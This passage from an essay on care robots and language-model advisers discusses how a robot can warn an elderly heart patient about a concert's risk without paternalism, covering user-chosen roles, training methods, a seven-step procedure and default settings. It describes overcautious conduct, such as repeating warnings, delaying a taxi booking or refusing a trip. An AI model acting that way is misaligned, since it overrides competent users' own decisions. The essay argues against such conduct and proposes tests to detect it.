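Ashton Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer a mode that aims at a user's long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and could pick one of three roles for the model. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a decision through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, using their goals or the evidence. Users could overrule it or change its role. Marta might want a coach for her exercises and a concierge for taxis.

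Training a model to advise without taking over is difficult because the results of advice appear days or weeks later. The cheapest proposed method scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. Another trains a second model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their later effects, for example by preferring those that users regret less.

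Regret would be a poor guide to Marta's medical risk. If a company followed up 1,000 women like her who had gone to a concert, each at an added heart attack risk of 1 in 22,000, there is about a 96% chance that the concerts would have caused no heart attacks. The answers would reveal a lot about who enjoyed the evening and almost nothing about the danger, so the model's risk estimate would have to come from medical evidence. A follow-up would also collect private information, and under the proposal it must be voluntary and collect as little as possible.

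The proposal addresses the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and overrule the model. It recommends auditing defaults, labels and wording because they can still steer people. Its comparison of a good adviser to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets is less reassuring, because a parent can refuse on the grounds that a child isn't yet competent to decide. Its other examples, a therapist and a mentor, are closer to what Marta needs, because they can disagree with her without controlling what she does.

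Mirsky counts training a model to flatter less as a form of disobedience, reasoning that the model then ignores a user's implicit wish for agreement. This uses the word too broadly. If Marta asked for honest advice, a model that tells her something unwelcome about her heart hasn't disobeyed her, and she can still go out. It would disobey her only if it then refused to book the taxi.

A manufacturer can also give a language model written instructions, such as "Give health advice once, then respect the user's decision", but the model may not always follow them. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that a neural network trained on care workers' behaviour can act inconsistently even in situations covered in its training. It would be safer to have the language model only explain the risk and let a simpler program with fixed rules control taxi bookings, messages and alarms, so that a badly worded answer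 couldn't cancel a booking.

The manufacturer would still have to test how the robot handles the conversation. One test could give the robot hundreds of differently worded refusals and check that it stops arguing and books the taxi. Another could change only the user's age, to see whether the robot argues more with a woman of 76 than with a woman of 46 who has the same risk. Ashton Anderson and colleagues propose that developers repeat such tests after every major update and compare which groups of people a model agrees with, challenges or refuses.

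### A procedure for the concert

The following procedure combines these designs with the earlier arguments about consent, pressure and capacity. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that Marta has asked to hear about anything that might affect her heart.

1. Check the data. The robot checks how recent her readings are and asks whether she has had any symptoms. If she has chest pain, she needs medical help, whatever her plans for Saturday.
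2. Warn her once and give the reasons. It tells her several days ahead, says how large the risk is and how uncertain the estimate is, and explains more if she asks.
3. Check her understanding. It asks whether anything was unclear and what she would do if her chest hurt during the concert.
4. Offer safer ways to go. It suggests a seat near the exit and an early taxi, so that she needn't rush.
5. Accept her answer. It records that she has decided and doesn't raise the risk again unless something relevant changes.
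6. Help her go. It books the taxi as quickly as it would for any other trip.
7. Call for aid only as she has agreed, or in an emergency when she can't answer for herself.

Some users would object to the warning itself. Hearing about a risk of 1 in 22,000 may spoil Marta's week without giving her any reason to change her plans. She should be able to set the smallest added risk she wants to hear about. If she chose 1 in 1,000, the robot would say nothing about this concert. But its estimate could be badly wrong, so when the uncertainty is large, it might have to tell her that it can't estimate the risk reliably.

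A long explanation could also overwhelm her. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which people worked better with a machine, and trusted it more, when they could request information when they needed it instead of getting a fixed sequence of explanations. The robot could therefore give the details of its calculation only when she asks.

Checking her understanding may be the most irritating step, since a competent woman of 76 might reasonably resent being quizzed by a machine. The robot should present the question as a check on its own explanation, and it shouldn't make the taxi depend on her reply. If she says, "I've had one heart attack and I know what to look for", that is enough. If her reply is seriously confused, the robot has reason to ring the person she has chosen for such occasions, because it can't assess her capacity by itself.

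Suggesting safer ways to go out could also pressure her to stay home, if the robot listed so many precautions that going out no longer seemed worth the trouble. It should offer two or three that would make a real difference, and drop any she declines.

If the robot repeats its warning uninvited after Marta has answered, it has to guess that she wants to reconsider, and it will often guess wrong. Some people do change their minds or forget what they have heard, and a last reminder on Saturday might help some of them. Marta can ask for one, and the robot can always answer if she brings up the subject.

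A robot that books the taxi is not vouching that her heart is fit for the outing, any more than a human helper would be, though the manufacturer might object that the booking looks like support for a dangerous outing. The robot should also do the job properly. If it keeps asking whether she is sure and the taxi arrives twenty minutes late as a result, it would defeat her choice almost as effectively as if it had never booked one.

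The hardest objections to the call for aid arise when Marta has chest pain, understands that it could be a heart attack and still refuses an ambulance. Calling anyway would override her refusal, though it might save her life. Many of the older people and carers in the ACCOMPANY groups would probably want the robot to call.

The robot should ask her about this situation long before it arises. If she told it always to call for help about chest pain, it can remind her and ask whether she still wants that. If she clearly refuses, it should watch for any change and call as soon as she stops responding. Someone who thinks a grave danger can justify overruling a competent person would have it call sooner. A designer who follows that view should tell users before they accept the robot, because some would choose a different robot.

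### Who controls the settings?

The procedure depends on choices that Marta makes on an ordinary day. She also needs sensible defaults for anything she hasn't considered.

| Setting | What Marta might choose | Before she has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects for warnings | Tablets, symptoms and outings | Urgent symptoms only |
| Smallest added risk to mention | 1 in 1,000 for outings | The robot asks before its first warning |
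| Number of reminders | Two for tablets, one for outings | One |
| Role in conversation | Coach for exercise, concierge for taxis | Concierge |
| Who may learn what | Her doctor sees irregular rhythms, and her daughter hears about emergencies | Nobody, except in an emergency |
| When to call for help after a fall | If she hasn't answered for two minutes | As soon as she doesn't respond |

A long list of settings can be as useless as a long consent form. Many users would keep the defaults, so the manufacturer would make many of the choices for them. The robot could introduce each setting when it first matters, and ask Marta after a few months whether any of them annoy her.

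Someone other than Marta may well set up the robot. Her daughter, for example, might turn on every alert with the best of intentions. The robot should read the settings to Marta before it starts to use them, and it should ask her before accepting any change from her daughter or a clinic. The manufacturer's software updates shouldn't reset her choices or add a new kind of report unless she agrees.

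Marta should also be able to change a setting by voice as soon as it bothers her. If she says "Stop telling me about my heart when I'm going out", the robot should tell her that it will still mention urgent symptoms, and otherwise do as she asks.
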